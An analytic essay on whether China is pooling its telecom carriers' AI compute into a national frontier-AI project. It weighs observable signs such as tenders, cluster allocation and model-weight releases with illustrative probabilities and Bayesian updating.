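Johnson argues convincingly that China's leaders care about frontier AI, but his evidence doesn't show that they want a single project. He describes the state coordinating separate developers rather than consolidating them: it builds computing centres and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance develop the technology. The public evidence about the carriers also fits ordinary industrial policy better than consolidation, because they are selling AI to many customers, buying from Chinese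 chipmakers and replacing lost telecom growth.

Beijing could still change its mind. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the country's technology and economy. American policy could also push Beijing towards pooling compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement of US controls would give the United States 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms could use in 2027. Under a softer approach, the gap would peak at seven times. A wider gap would strengthen the case for putting China's best chips into one project.

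### Signs that would separate the two

The carriers would buy more machines under either a national project or industrial policy. The main difference is who gets to use the machines. Industrial policy spreads compute among many customers, while a national project requires the power to give one training run priority over all other users' work.

The percentages below are illustrative guesses. Each is the chance that outsiders would learn of the sign within a year. The first column is for a national project that uses the carriers' compute alongside normal industrial policy, and the second is for industrial policy alone.

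| Sign | National project | Industrial policy alone | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large supernode tenders continue | 75% | 70% | Yes |
| Machines stay full, but revenue for each unit of compute falls | 20% | 15% | No at China Mobile |
| Leading developers stop releasing model weights | 60% | 35% | No at China Telecom |
| One lab takes most of a large new cluster | 40% | 20% | Unclear |
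| Tenders stop while new computer halls keep filling | 15% | 3% | No, because tenders continue |
| Rival labs second researchers to one state-backed team | 30% | 5% | Unclear |
| Several large clusters drop their customers at once | 20% | 2% | Unclear |
| Two carriers reserve large clusters for the same training run | 30% | 3% | Unclear |

In each row, the ratio between the two percentages matters more than the percentages themselves. Continued tenders are likely with or without a national project, so seeing them is weak evidence either way. Two carriers reserving clusters for the same run would be ten times as likely under a national project, because competing companies rarely have a commercial reason to do that.

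A lab taking over one large cluster is harder to interpret, because the state might have arranged it or the lab might simply need chips. Such takeovers are becoming more likely even without state direction. According to Rhodium Group, an American rule issued in November 2026 closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent US chips in overseas data centres. Labs that lose access to those chips will look for replacements at home.

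Falling revenue is also a weak sign of consolidation. A national project that paid the carriers too little rent would reduce their revenue, but so would a price war, and a project that paid full rent would not reduce it.

The percentages for lost customers are low because outsiders might never hear about the losses. For example, a national project may have a 40% chance of clearing several clusters, but the press might report only half of those cases, which gives the 20% in the table.

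### Why another tender changes little

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a national project is using the carriers' compute, and then a carrier opens another large tender. With the percentages in the table, the new probability is:

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 10.6%

The tender raises the analyst's estimate by less than one percentage point. It may be worth 30 billion yuan, but its size alone is poor evidence of a national project because China Mobile has already announced plans to spend much more on computing in 2027.

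Several tenders aren't much stronger evidence than one. If the analyst applied the same calculation to all three big autumn orders, the probability would reach 12%. Even that is too high, because a single budget or government target could explain all three, and the analyst would then be counting the same evidence more than once.

Now suppose that several large clusters drop their customers at the same time:

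(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 53%

One such report would change the estimate far more than any number of ordinary tenders. The analyst would still need to check for a mundane explanation, such as a fault or upgrade that affected all the sites.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. An analyst who began at 2% would reach only 17% after the same news, while one who began at 30% would reach 81%. People who disagree about Beijing's intentions could therefore still disagree after the same event, although all of them should become more worried.

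A year without any report of customers losing clusters would be only weak evidence against a national project. It would lower the analyst's estimated probability of such a project from 10% to 8.3%. In this example, a national project has an 80% chance of producing no such report, either because it didn't need to remove customers or because nobody found out.

A tender with unusual features could be more informative. An order for 300,000 cards at one site, with no plan to rent them out, would be hard to explain as ordinary business. So would a joint order from China Mobile and China Telecom for one training cluster. In both cases, the useful evidence would be the machines' intended users and location, not just their number.

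### What had happened by December 2026

Continued buying was the only sign in the table that had clearly appeared by early December, and it is the least informative one. China Mobile and China Telecom both opened large tenders in November, so the carriers were not making all their purchases in secret, though they could have made some that way.

Two other signs suggested normal business. China Telecom was still releasing its models and describing the clusters that trained them. At China Mobile, revenue from intelligent computing services rose 130% in the year to the first half of 2026, while total AI compute grew about 84% between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a large unpaid project had been using the company's machines, revenue would probably have grown more slowly than capacity.

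Public information does not settle the four signs marked "unclear", including the three that bear most directly on who controls the machines. The carriers don't publish each cluster's customers or lost contracts, so their high utilisation rates could come from one very large user or thousands of small ones. China Mobile has set aside some compute for its token platform, but that platform serves paying customers. He Zhongjiang holds posts at both China Telecom and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but that is far from a team of researchers from rival labs.

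China Mobile's November order should provide better evidence in 2027. A national project will look less likely if the company spreads the 52,160 cards among its regional centres and advertises them to customers. If most of them go to one site and are never advertised for rent, analysts will have reason to find out who is using them.
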